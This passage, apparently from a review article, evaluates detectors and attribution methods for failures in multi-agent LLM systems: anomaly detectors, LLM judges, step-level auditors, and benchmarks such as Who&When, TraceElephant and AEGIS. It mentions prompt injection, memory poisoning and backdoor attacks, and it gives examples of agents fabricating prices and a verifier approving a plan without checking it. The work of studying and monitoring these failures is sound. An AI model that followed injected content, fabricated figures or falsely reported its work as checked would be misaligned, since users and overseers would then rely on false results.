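Solomon and colleagues compared their detectors with two main alternatives. One was an LLM judge, GPT-4o, which read each agent's input and output along with a list of failure types. The other was LogBERT, a model that learns the normal order of events in a log and flags surprising sequences. The table gives F1 scores for the CrewAI applications when their agents used GPT-4o mini. Direct injection scores are averages over the three attacks.

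| Failure | Measurements only | Text only | Combined | LLM judge | LogBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.722 | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.332 | 0.320 |
| Bias | 0.605 | 0.632 | 0.661 | 0.909 | 0.640 |
| Direct injection | 0.734 | 0.819 | 0.803 | 0.750 | 0.665 |
| Indirect injection | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.681 | 0.960 |
| Memory poisoning | 0.626 | 0.714 | 0.536 | 0.814 | 0.765 |

Because half of the test runs are failures, a program that flags every run has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The combined detector's F1 of 0.661 on bias and LogBERT's average F1 on direct injection are both slightly below that. The judge's 0.681 on indirect injection is hardly better, because it also flagged 87% of the normal runs.

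F1 can also make a detector look worse than it is. The judge's F1 of 0.332 on hallucination is far below 0.667, but its verdicts were right 57% of the time. It caught only 21% of hallucinated runs and wrongly flagged 6.4% of normal ones. The combined detector caught 65% and wrongly flagged 12%.

Part of the judge's poor result may come from HalluCheck's labels. The prompt asks the judge whether an output invents something or contradicts the input, and an agent that guesses the wrong question does neither. The choice of judge also matters, since GPT-4o mini, the cheaper model, scored 0.571 on the same traces. Both models date from 2024.

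A third method for hallucination came very close to the combined detector's F1. It had each agent repeat its task five more times and flagged the original result if it disagreed with the majority. This gave an F1 of 0.727, but with a very different mix of errors: it caught 84% of the hallucinated runs and wrongly flagged 47% of the normal ones. (The margins that Solomon and colleagues report come from repeating the experiment with different random seeds. They don't show how much the scores would change with another 200 traces.)

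The judge's lead is much clearer on bias. Biased answers to BBQ questions can be recognised from the text alone, and GPT-4o got 91% of the verdicts right. Solomon and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders do poorly because the bias comes from the model's training data, which would make biased and unbiased runs look much the same.

The combined detector was right 48% of the time on memory poisoning, no better than chance, while the text-only detector was right 72% of the time. The poisoned text seems to have barely changed the measurements, so adding them made detection worse. When Solomon and colleagues fed both text and measurements into a single autoencoder from the start, F1 rose to 0.745 on memory poisoning but fell to 0.678 on hallucination.

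They prefer the combined detector overall and report that its average F1 is 0.754, higher than that of any method they compare it with. This average counts each of the three direct injections separately. By the same calculation, their own text-only detector averages 0.772 and raises slightly fewer false alarms.

The autoencoders' best-supported advantage is speed. The combined detector takes 0.057 seconds per run on average and uses no tokens, while the fastest method based on a language model takes 8.4 seconds, about 148 times as long. Eight seconds may not matter for a trip plan that takes minutes to write, but the extra time and tokens matter more if a developer wants to check every one of several thousand runs a day.

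### What else differed between failed and normal runs?

The results on HalluCheck may also be explained by the detector recognising hard questions. Normal runs come from questions the agents answered correctly, and hallucinated runs from questions they got wrong. If the questions they got wrong have longer passages or more complicated wording, the runs will differ in duration and token use even if hallucinating affects neither. The detector's 35 measurements also include the length of the input and a score for its complexity. Running the same question many times and comparing the runs that hallucinated with those that didn't would test this explanation.

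Comparisons between failure types are also uncertain, because on CrewAI each type comes from a different application. Indirect injection may be easier to detect than bias, or runs of the Instagram application may be more uniform than runs of BiasCheck. The attack with false information is the only one that Solomon and colleagues tried in three applications, and the F1 for detecting it varied widely.

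| Application | Combined detector | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trip Planner on CrewAI | 0.833 | 0.800 |
| Trip Planner on LangGraph | 0.698 | 0.952 |
| GenFic on LangGraph | 0.990 | 0.885 |

Even for the same attack on much the same task, which detector performs best depends on the platform. The most reliable data for comparing attacks come from the CrewAI Trip Planner, where the three direct injections share one set of normal runs. At a false positive rate of 24%, the combined detector caught every exhaustion attack, 88% of the attacks with false information and 64% of the backdoors.

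Switching the agents' model to o3-mini also had a large effect. The combined detector's F1 on hallucination fell from 0.733 to 0.599, which Solomon and colleagues attribute to the model's shorter outputs. On bias, the detector that uses only measurements improved from 0.605 to 0.796 and overtook the GPT-4o judge. A developer who relied on the first table could easily have chosen the wrong detector for o3-mini.

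After the detector flags a run, a language model reads the trace and names the type of failure. It correctly named 78% of the biased runs but misnamed most of the hallucinations, indirect injections and memory attacks. Solomon and colleagues suggest that it confuses attacks with hallucinations because in both cases the agent's output doesn't follow from what it was asked. A developer who wrongly believes an agent is hallucinating may rewrite its prompt and never look for a poisoned database.

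### If one run in a hundred fails

Over all seven tests on CrewAI, the combined detector has an average recall of 0.768 and an average false positive rate of 0.267. With $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false positive rate and $\pi$ for the share of runs that fail,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

In the test set, $\pi$ is 0.5 and precision is 74%, so about three alarms in four are real. Suppose a deployed system has 10,000 runs and 100 of them fail. The detector catches 77 of the failures but also flags 2,643 of the 9,900 normal runs. Precision falls to 2.8%, and someone has to read about 35 flagged traces for every failure found.

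For half of the alarms to be real at this failure rate, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.8%. A test with 100 normal runs can't establish that, because a detector with no false alarms in those runs could still have a false positive rate of up to 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.8% would take nearly 400 normal runs without a false alarm.

The language model that names the failure can also reduce false alarms, because it may declare a flagged run normal. In a single trial on the same applications, this second check cut the average false positive rate from 28% to 10%. Solomon and colleagues call the loss of recall slight, but recall fell from 76% to 68%. If one run in a hundred failed, precision would still be only about 6%. The check would also add several seconds and thousands of tokens to each flagged run, but it wouldn't slow the others.

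A false positive rate measured in a test may not hold once the system changes, either. Rewording one agent's description in the Trip Planner raised the rate only from 25% to 27%, but giving the agents a new weather tool raised it to 89%. Retraining the detector takes less than five minutes on a graphics card. Collecting a new set of normal runs probably takes longer, since each run is a complete trip plan by three agents. Dubey found a similar problem when the model changed. A monitor set up on runs of Qwen2.5-7B raised false alarms in 75% of normal runs by Llama-3.1-8B.

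### Raising the alarm before the run ends

Solomon and colleagues call their detector real-time because it returns a result in a fraction of a second, but they tested it on complete traces. By the time a run has finished, the agents may have wasted their budget or booked the wrong hotel. Li, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, looked for simple warning signs during the run, such as loops, unreliable tools and searches that find little new. Their system has an orchestrator, a search agent and an execution agent. In failed runs with at least one warning, the agents used an average of 58.1% of their tokens after the first warning.

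In a pilot with ten tasks, Li and colleagues used the warnings to make the agents vary their searches or provide evidence. The share of tokens used after a warning fell from 63.8% to 30.4%. That suggests less waste, but the share would also fall if the warnings came later, and ten tasks are too few to be conclusive.

Other detectors try to recognise the mistake itself. In *AgentForesight*, an auditor reads the run so far after every step and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that names an agent and a step. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind AgentChaosBench, trained the auditor from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Their dataset, AFTraj-2K, has about 2,300 runs on mathematics, programming and general assistance. Some of the failures occurred naturally, and language models voted on which step was decisive. For the rest, the researchers replaced one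 turn of a successful run with a faulty one, let the agents carry on, and kept the run if it failed.

Training has two stages. The auditor first sees pairs of unfinished runs that differ by a single turn, one ending just before the decisive error and the other just after it, and learns to give opposite verdicts. It then receives a reward for each verdict, and the reward is higher the closer the verdict is to the right step.

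On runs held back from training, the auditor raised a false alarm in 2.4% of successful runs and found the exact step in 59.5% of failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model working from a prompt, found the step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised a false alarm in 43.2% of successful ones. The smaller model's main advantage is therefore its lower false-alarm rate. Even so, if one run in a hundred failed, at most one in five of its alarms would point to the right step of a real failure.

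The comparison favours the trained auditor because it was trained on runs made in the same way as the test runs. If the inserted turns differ in style from the agents' own writing, it may also have learned to recognise that style. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested it on *Who&When*, which they had not used for training, and report that it named the right step in 57.7% of cases, against 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both percentages are possible only if the two models were scored on different numbers of runs, most likely because runs without an alarm were not counted. The simplest fit is 15 correct steps out of 26 for the auditor and 16 out of 43 for DeepSeek, which would mean that the auditor flagged fewer runs but found no more errors.

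Labels for individual steps are expensive. *PrefixGuard* (2026) needs only the final result of each run, and learns which patterns in an unfinished run tend to precede failure. Dubey's monitor doesn't need failed runs at all. It predicts the measurements of the next step, compares them with what happens, and adds up the surprises:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa).$$

Here $z_t$ is the surprise at step $t$, and $\kappa$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and an alarm threshold of 3, a single surprise of 4 triggers the alarm at once, and a surprise of 1 at every step triggers it at the seventh step. The monitor takes about 0.2 milliseconds to score a step, whereas AgentForesight calls a 7-billion-parameter model.

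On AFTraj-2K, this saving came with poor detection. When Dubey set the threshold to allow 5% false alarms, the monitor detected 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random flagging would. In 61% of the failed runs, at most three steps followed the error, so surprises had little time to add up.

Dubey's results also cast doubt on the idea that hallucination affects time and cost. In a run where an agent fabricated a figure, the monitor's score did not change, because inventing a number took no more steps or tool calls than reading one. Yet Solomon and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.722 on HalluCheck using such measurements alone. The two results are compatible if HalluCheck's measurements mostly reflect how hard the questions were.

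Dubey uses ordinary code to catch invented figures. One check requires every amount of money an agent states to appear in a tool's result or follow from one by arithmetic. It would flag a made-up breakfast price of €14 in the Lisbon itinerary but accept the €95 from the wrong row, since that number is on the page. Two other checks recalculate the final total and confirm that the agent made every required tool call. On one set of runs, recalculating the totals caught 60% of the failures with no false alarms in 63 normal runs, and adding the check on tool calls raised this to 96%. The monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. On 120 later runs with new tasks, the two checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms. The tasks suited these checks because each task had a total to recalculate and a known list of required calls.

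Dubey then used these alarms to repair runs. The software restarted each of 55 failed runs from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. Restarting alone fixed 16%. Telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%, and raised the success rate over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. Also giving it the details of the error, which included the correct total in about half the cases, fixed only 36%.

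## Can a method find the agent and the step that caused a failure?

Dubey could restart failed runs at a sensible point because ordinary code had already found a wrong total or a missing tool call. Developers have less information about most failures, so someone has to read the trace to find which agent and step were responsible. Failure attribution methods try to automate this. The task is hard partly because the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026).

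### Which correction would have saved the run?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts:

$$C(\tau) = \{(i,t) : Z(\tau) = 1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0\}, \qquad (i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\in C(\tau)} t.$$

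Here $Z$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the run $\tau$ after correcting agent $i$'s action at step $t$. AgentHallu uses nearly the same definition.

Whether a mistake counts as decisive depends on what happens after it is corrected. Zhang and colleagues keep the earlier steps and adjust the later ones "accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes almost any first mistake decisive. Suppose the Lisbon team's researcher misspells a museum's name at step 2 and misreads the hotel price at step 5. Correcting step 2 and everything after it also yields an affordable itinerary, so the misspelling counts as decisive. On a stricter reading, the agents would continue on their own after the correction, but testing this requires rerunning the system, and the annotators worked from logs.

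The annotators' instructions also differ from the formula. Annotators had to choose the agent with the most serious mistake before choosing a step, and if no agent had made an obvious mistake, they had to choose one anyway. If the researcher makes a small mistake early and the writer makes a much worse one later, the formula and the instructions can point to different agents.

Scoring is simple once the labels exist. For $N$ failed runs, with $\hat a_k$ and $\hat t_k$ as the predicted agent and step in run $k$ and $a_k^*$ and $t_k^*$ as the labels,

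$$\text{Acc}_{\text{agent}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat a_k = a_k^*], \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{step}}(\delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\,|\hat t_k - t_k^*| \le \delta\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and for 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ is the tolerance in steps. If the label is step 12 and a method answers step 14, the answer is wrong when $\delta = 0$ but right when $\delta = 2$. A tolerance of two accepts up to five different steps, which is too lenient to be very informative when the log has only ten.

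### The first results on *Who&When*

The *Who&When* dataset contains 184 failed runs on questions from GAIA and from AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web tasks. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled a new team of agents for each question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system with hand-designed agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the runs, or 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed these until all three agreed.

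Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting GPT-4o. In the *all-at-once* method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the *step-by-step* method, it reads a growing part of the log and stops at the first error it finds. In the *binary search* method, it picks which half of the log contains the error and repeats this within that half until one step remains. Each cell in the table gives two accuracy percentages, the first for when the model was given the correct answer to the question and the second for when it was not.

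| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3 / 51.1 | 55.2 / 53.4 | 12.5 / 13.5 | 5.3 / 3.5 |
| Step by step | 35.2 / 26.0 | 34.5 / 32.8 | 25.5 / 15.3 | 7.0 / 8.8 |
| Binary search | 44.1 / 30.1 | 51.7 / 36.2 | 24.0 / 16.6 | 6.9 / 6.9 |
| Random guess, as reported | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

The model was best at naming the agent that caused the failure when it read the whole log, probably because it could compare all the agents' contributions. It was better at naming the step when it read the log in pieces. The best scores in the abstract, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, are simple averages over the four conditions.

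The abstract adds that some methods did worse than chance, but this depends on a doubtful baseline. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the average length of the generated teams' logs as 8.7 steps. Since these logs all have between 5 and 10 steps, a uniform guess would be right at most 12.6% of the time, not the 19.1% used as the baseline. All-at-once prompting therefore finds the step in these logs about as often as guessing would, which is still a poor result. The baseline for identifying the agent in Magentic-One's logs is too low, because a uniform guess among at most five agents is right at least 20% of the time.

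On Magentic-One, the methods found the right step in only two to five runs each, too few to rank them. Reasoning models did not change the results much. OpenAI's o1 found the step in 13.8% of runs (eight runs) when it read the log step by step, and DeepSeek-R1 found it in 6.9%. In logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy.

With a tolerance of five steps, all-at-once prompting was right in 43.1% of the Magentic-One runs, up from about 4%. A developer could then read eleven steps instead of the fifty or so in an average log, but in more than half of the runs the labelled step would not be among them. The methods were more useful over many runs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault, which tells a developer where to start. (A method that blames the browsing agent by default would get this right too.)

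### Better methods, and how they get their scores

By September 2026, the scores were much higher. Wang and colleagues report that their method, DCFA, found 53.2% of the steps that caused failures in the generated teams' runs with DeepSeek-R1 and 24.1% in Magentic-One's runs with GPT-5. AgentForesight's 57.7% on *Who&When* is not comparable with these scores because it probably leaves out runs in which the auditor raised no alarm.

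A newer model was not enough by itself. With the original all-at-once prompt, GPT-5 found 15.9% and 3.4% of the steps, hardly more than GPT-4o. DCFA divides the work as follows:

1. A model lists every step that looks suspicious, with a reason.
2. It draws a graph of how the steps depend on each other. An arrow from one step to a later one means that, in the model's judgement, the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about.
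3. It proposes a decisive error from the graph and the log.
4. A smaller model checks the neighbouring steps. For each one, it imagines a run in which everything up to that step is correct and the rest stays as it was, and predicts the final answer.
5. The method chooses among the steps whose correction moved the predicted answer closer to the right one.

DCFA never runs the agents again, so these "corrections" are guesses about what would have happened. It also needs the correct answer to the question, which a developer has for a benchmark but usually not for a user's request. The last two steps raised average accuracy from 30.1% to 32.7%, while the time per run rose from 32 to 300 seconds.

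The strongest rival, ECHO, found at most 40.5% of the failure-causing steps in the generated teams' runs and 20.7% in Magentic-One's. DCFA's lead there is only two runs. ECHO has no official code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt it from its paper. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild several methods, including ECHO and AgenTracer. They could not match the published figures and left these methods out of their own comparison.

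### What did each agent actually see?

The logs in *Who&When* record what each agent wrote but not the exact input it received. Suppose the researcher's message contains the hotel's prices for January and June, and the planner uses the January price. Nobody can tell from the log whether the planner ignored the June price or the software cut the message short before the planner saw it. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 runs and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure.

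Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-agent. SWE-agent is a single agent that repairs software, and its planning and tool-using modules count as components. Chen and colleagues placed a program between each system and its language model to record every request and response. For each step, the trace contains the agent's complete input, its output and any tool calls with their results. It also includes the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's code. Each run comes with an environment for repeating it.

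Three annotators with experience in debugging such systems chose the responsible component and step. In the first round, before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (similar to Cohen's kappa, but usable with more than two annotators). They then settled the uncertain cases together. Chen and colleagues write that the annotators divided the traces among themselves in the first round, so it is unclear how many traces the agreement figures cover.

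The next table shows how accuracy depends on the contents of the trace. GPT-4o received the correct answer or the test results and could look up individual steps as needed.

| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and the description of the system | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

Chen and colleagues report relative gains of 22% in finding the agent and 76% in finding the step, and conclude that finding the step depends more on complete information. In percentage points, however, the gains are 12 and 13, so the extra information helped about equally with both. In the table, inputs and system descriptions also help much more together than either does alone, perhaps because a model can judge an agent's input better when it knows what that agent was supposed to do.

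Even when it could see everything, the model missed 70% of the steps that caused failures. In Magentic-One runs, it found 52% of the errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. An early error is often a bad division of the task, which can look reasonable until a search returns nothing twenty steps later.

Repeating part of the run helped a little, finding the right step in six more of the 220 runs. The model first named up to three suspicious steps. The software then replayed the run up to each of them, changed the agent's input so that the agent would avoid the supposed mistake, and checked the next three steps. Chen and colleagues did not let the runs continue to the end, because they had found that many systems fail even after a good correction. This sensibly saves computation, but the replay can show only that the agents behaved better for a while, not that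 the correction would have made the run succeed.

### Can experts defend different causes?

Two analysts may disagree about what caused a failure because they would have solved the task differently. For example, an analyst who expects the team to search the web first might blame the agent that started writing code, while one who finds the code acceptable might blame a later step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore rejects the idea that every failure has one correct attribution.

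Three engineers with at least five years of experience in AI, hired after interviews and trial tasks, annotated the same 289 runs for the benchmark MP-Bench, 169 from Magentic-One and 120 from CaptainAgent. For every step, each engineer decided whether it had contributed to the failure and, if so, wrote down why and what the agent should have done instead. This took about 115 hours per person. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by one.

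These figures are weaker evidence against single causes than they appear, because the annotators could mark as many steps as they liked. A disagreement over a trivial slip counts as much as one over the main mistake, and one strict annotator could account for a large share of the steps that only one person marked. Two annotators can agree on the worst error in a run and disagree about five others. The relevant test would ask each annotator for one decisive step. Chen and colleagues did this, and an alpha of 0.64 suggests that experts often agree on the step but are far from unanimous.

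MP-Bench keeps all the marked steps and ranks them by the share of annotators who marked them. A model diagnoses each run three times, and the benchmark ranks its answers in the same way. The score compares the two rankings:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{g_k}{\log_2(k+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible ranking}}.$$

In the simpler of the benchmark's two versions, $g_k$ is the share of annotators who marked the step that the model ranked $k$th. Suppose all three annotators marked the researcher's message and one of them also marked the planner's. A model that ranks the researcher's message first and the planner's second scores 1. A model that reverses the order scores 0.80, though its exact step accuracy would be 0.

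When the top five places in each ranking were counted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on Magentic-One's runs and 0.80 on CaptainAgent's, while random rankings scored 0.24 and 0.42. From such results, In and colleagues conclude that the poor scores on *Who&When* came from the benchmark's assumption that each failure has a single cause, not from the models.

The first half of this claim is plausible, since a benchmark that accepts only one answer will reject some good ones. But the comparison changes the models, the runs and the scoring rule at once. A fairer test would score the same answers under both rules. The new rule is also easier to satisfy, because it gives credit for any step that an annotator marked.

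Repeated answers from one model also show little sign of representing different points of view. The three answers should be nearly identical at a temperature of 0, yet lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.592 to 0.587 and left GPT-5.1's at 0.552, using the stricter version of the score averaged over all runs. Asking three different models helped more. On Magentic-One's runs, the best trio scored 0.50, and the best single model scored 0.44.

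### One agent errs and another fails to check

Suppose the Lisbon team also has a verifier that must compare every price with the hotel's page. At step 5, the researcher reports €95 a night. At step 12, the verifier approves the plan without opening the page. The user gets an itinerary they can't afford, and correcting either agent's mistake would have prevented it.

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| *Who&When*, formula: the earliest correction that saves the run | The researcher, step 5 |
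| *Who&When*, instructions: the agent with the most serious mistake | A matter of judgement |
| TraceElephant: the step at which failure becomes inevitable | The verifier, step 12 |
| MP-Bench: every step that an expert marks | Probably both, ranked by votes |

The answer "the researcher, step 5" would be right by *Who&When*'s formula and wrong on TraceElephant, and the seven-step difference is too large for any reasonable tolerance to allow. Some answers that these benchmarks count as errors may therefore be correct under another rule.

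TraceElephant's verdict depends on what the verifier was supposed to do. Chen and colleagues define a failure as inevitable once every possible continuation of the run fails. Applied literally, this definition would place nearly all blame at the end of the run, because some later agent could always happen to reopen the hotel's page. They avoid this by asking whether a later agent was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake. If the verifier's prompt had mentioned only spelling, the researcher would be blamed instead. Prompts are often vague about such duties, so two careful annotators can disagree about this too.

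The formula in *Who&When* also has trouble when a run contains two independent errors. If the researcher gets the hotel price wrong and the writer puts the flight on the wrong day, correcting only one of these errors doesn't produce a usable itinerary, so on the stricter reading the run has no decisive error. Wang and colleagues address this by choosing the correction that would improve the result most.

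They illustrate the idea with a run from *Who&When* in which a team had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, the web agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. At step 9, the orchestrator passed them on without checking. At step 12, the assistant made up a solution from them, and the team answered "k" when the right character was a backtick. Wang and colleagues blame step 12 because, they argue, correcting either earlier step would not have been enough. But this conclusion relies on a model's prediction, and with complete definitions at step 8, the assistant might well have found the backtick.

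Reruns could settle such cases better than argument. A developer could correct each mistake separately, let the agents finish twenty times after each correction, and report how often they succeed. If the Lisbon team delivered an affordable plan in 18 of 20 runs after the first correction and in 15 of 20 after the second, both mistakes would count as causes, and the developer could compare how much each correction helps. A single label can still help a developer decide where to look first, but repairing only the researcher agent leaves a verifier that will approve the next wrong price.

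### Listing every error, or naming only its kind

*TRAIL* includes every error its annotators found rather than choosing one as the cause. Its 148 traces contain 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace, and 575 of the 1,987 spans have at least one. The error categories cover reasoning, planning and coordination, and technical problems such as rate limits and failed logins. Some errors in the programming traces are partly artificial, because the researchers added awkward instructions, such as limits on output length, to provoke them.

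When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on a measure that requires both the right category and the right location. Even if a model scored perfectly, the developer would still have to work out which errors made the run fail. In one trace, for example, the agent printed more text than its instructions allowed. The annotators rated that error's impact as medium, but a developer can't tell from the label or the rating whether the run would have succeeded if the error had been corrected.

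Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, test whether an LLM judge is better at identifying which of MAST's 14 failure modes a trace shows if it knows the team's topology. The judge does not have to find the agent or step that caused the failure. One stage of their method works out from the messages who communicates with whom. The judge then receives the trace, the name of the topology, a short description of that topology's typical failures, and the frequency of each mode in earlier traces with the same topology.

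On 851 traces from the MAST data, this information raised a small GPT model's average F1 across the 14 failure modes from 0.173 to 0.350. The larger GPT-5.4 improved only from 0.372 to 0.399. The small model still scored 0.346 when the software had to work out the topology itself, which it did correctly for 93.8% of the traces. Liu and colleagues estimate that for 1,000 runs of one system, the small model with this information would cost about 6% as much as GPT-5.4.

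However, each framework in this test has only one topology. ChatDev is always layered, Magentic-One is always centralised, and MetaGPT always uses a shared pool of messages. Telling the judge the topology therefore also identifies the framework, and the frequencies show which labels that framework's traces usually have. The small model may have gained mostly from these frequencies and little from the pattern of communication. On 961 traces with injected faults, which come from other programs and include decentralised teams, the small model gained much less, rising from 0.304 to 0.321. GPT-5.4 rose from 0.320 to 0.356, a slightly larger gain than on the MAST traces. Liu and colleagues also built 408 traces in which one program runs all four topologies, which could distinguish between the two explanations. The software recognised the topology in 76.5% of these traces, and they report that each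 topology's typical failures were broadly the same as in the other two sets, but not whether knowing the topology improved the judge's diagnoses.

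## Do results on injected faults hold for failures that arise by themselves?

Telling a small GPT model the team's topology helped it much less on traces with injected faults than on the MAST traces. The gap may have causes other than the injection, but researchers who used only one set would have judged the method differently depending on which they chose. Many tests of detectors use only injected faults.

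### What injection gains and what it gives up

Injecting faults saves labelling time. *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used injection to produce 9,533 labelled failures. Labelling that many would have taken about 4,300 hours at the pace of the experts who labelled *Who&When*.

Researchers can also repeat an injected fault as many times as they want. Information withholding accounts for 0.85% of the labels in the MAST data but 6.9% in AEGIS, which has 1,713 examples of it. Zhang and colleagues' AgentChaosBench has exactly 25 runs of every fault. Collections of natural failures, such as *Who&When*, don't offer this control. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. It planted one error in each of 42 reasoning traces because natural errors would have differed from one presentation to the next.

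When researchers control how often each fault occurs, they can't learn from their data how often it occurs in use. A single fault per run is also unusual, since annotators found an average of 5.7 errors in each TRAIL trace. Even for one failure, In and colleagues argue, experts can justifiably name several causes.

Many injectors also start from successful runs, so they cover only tasks that the team can solve. Natural failures are probably more common on tasks that are too hard for it, where the trace may contain many detours and repeated attempts before the decisive mistake. Some failed runs end without an answer. Wang and colleagues found that the surrounding software, rather than an agent, ended nearly half of the runs in one part of their data. Finally, a language model often writes the injected errors, and a detector may learn to recognise that model's style.

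### AEGIS: trained on injected errors, tested on natural ones

Kong and colleagues started with runs that teams from six frameworks had completed correctly. Every agent used GPT-4o mini at temperature 0. For each run, they planned which agents should make which of MAST's 14 kinds of error. Another language model carried out the plan by changing either what an agent read or what it wrote. For example, it might add an infinite loop in a programming task or a plausible miscalculation in a maths problem. They kept a run only if the team then failed, which happened in 34% of attempts with the framework DyLAN and in 77% with debates.

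The label lists every injected error, 2.6 per run on average. If a run fails after three injected errors, one of them may have been enough, but the label still lists all three as causes.

Kong and colleagues trained small open models on about 7,100 runs and set aside another 600 for testing. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct label. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own diagnoses and gets partial credit for naming the right agent or the right kind of error. The table gives F1, in percent, for naming the responsible agents. The natural failures come from *Who&When*.

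| Model | Injected: untrained | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement | Natural: untrained | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 | 60.0 | 35.4 | 40.9 | 43.5 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.8 | 76.5 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 51.1 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 21.3 | 64.8 | 45.9 | 27.8 | 45.5 | 50.9 |

On average, fine-tuning added 39 points to scores on injected failures and 7 to scores on natural ones. Reinforcement learning added 15 points on injected failures and 13 on natural ones, so most of its gain carried over. When Kong and colleagues fine-tuned for longer, scores on injected failures kept rising, but scores on the natural failures in *Who&When* peaked after two passes through the data and then fell. They suspect that the model had begun to learn the style of the synthetic data. They used this result to decide to stop at two passes, which slightly inflates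 the fine-tuned models' scores on natural failures.

Part of the gap may have a simpler cause. *Who&When* blames one agent per run, while the injector targeted an average of 3.6 of the four agents in the framework MacNet and 3.0 of four in AgentVerse. Judging by these averages, a program that blamed every agent in every run would score roughly 80% on the injected test set, about as much as the best trained model. A program that always named exactly one guilty agent would score below 60%. The fine-tuned models may therefore have improved largely by blaming more agents. (The random baseline that Kong and colleagues report, 4.5%, is much too low to reveal this.)

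The fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model scored 27.5% at naming the kind of error on injected failures and 9.9% on natural ones, where random guessing scores 8.7%. The natural failures were not labeled by kind of error, so Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned labels from the annotators' written explanations, and some may be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6% at naming the responsible agent in natural failures without any training on injected ones, slightly better than any of the trained models, though the trained models are probably much cheaper to run.

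Kong and colleagues offer two reasons to think their data are realistic. First, three experts classified the errors in 100 injected runs and agreed with the program's labels nearly as well (kappa 0.81) as with each other (0.85). The injected errors are therefore recognisable, but that could be because they are unusually obvious. Second, in a numerical comparison of the texts, the injected runs differed from natural ones about as much as two sets of natural runs did from each other. But the comparison used whole runs, and an injected error may be only a few sentences long. A better test would be whether a classifier can tell injected errors from natural ones.

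### AgenTracer: labels from replay and injection

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than AgentChaosBench, also used runs that had failed naturally. DeepSeek-R1, which was given the correct answer to the task, proposed a correction to the first step, and the agents continued from there. If they still failed, the procedure moved to the second step, and so on. The first step whose correction led to success was labelled as the decisive error. This follows the strict reading of the term, but each correction was rerun only once, so a lucky success can produce a wrong label.

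For successful runs, they reversed the procedure. DeepSeek-R1 corrupted one step, the agents continued from there, and the run entered the dataset if it then failed. Together, the two methods produced 2,476 labelled failures in programming, maths and general assistance.

Zhang and colleagues used these to train Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. Half of the reward was for naming the right agent and half for naming the right step. An answer one step away from the label earned 61% of the credit for the step, and an answer two steps away earned 14%. The next table gives the percentage of runs in which each model found the exact step without access to the correct answer to the task.

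| Test runs | Qwen3-8B, untrained | AgenTracer | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data, programming (147) | 1.2 | 18.9 | 11.0 |
| Own data, maths (63) | 13.0 | 57.6 | 46.0 |
| Own data, general assistance (56) | 15.3 | 35.6 | 29.8 |
| *Who&When*, generated teams (126) | 5.6 | 37.3 | 38.8 |
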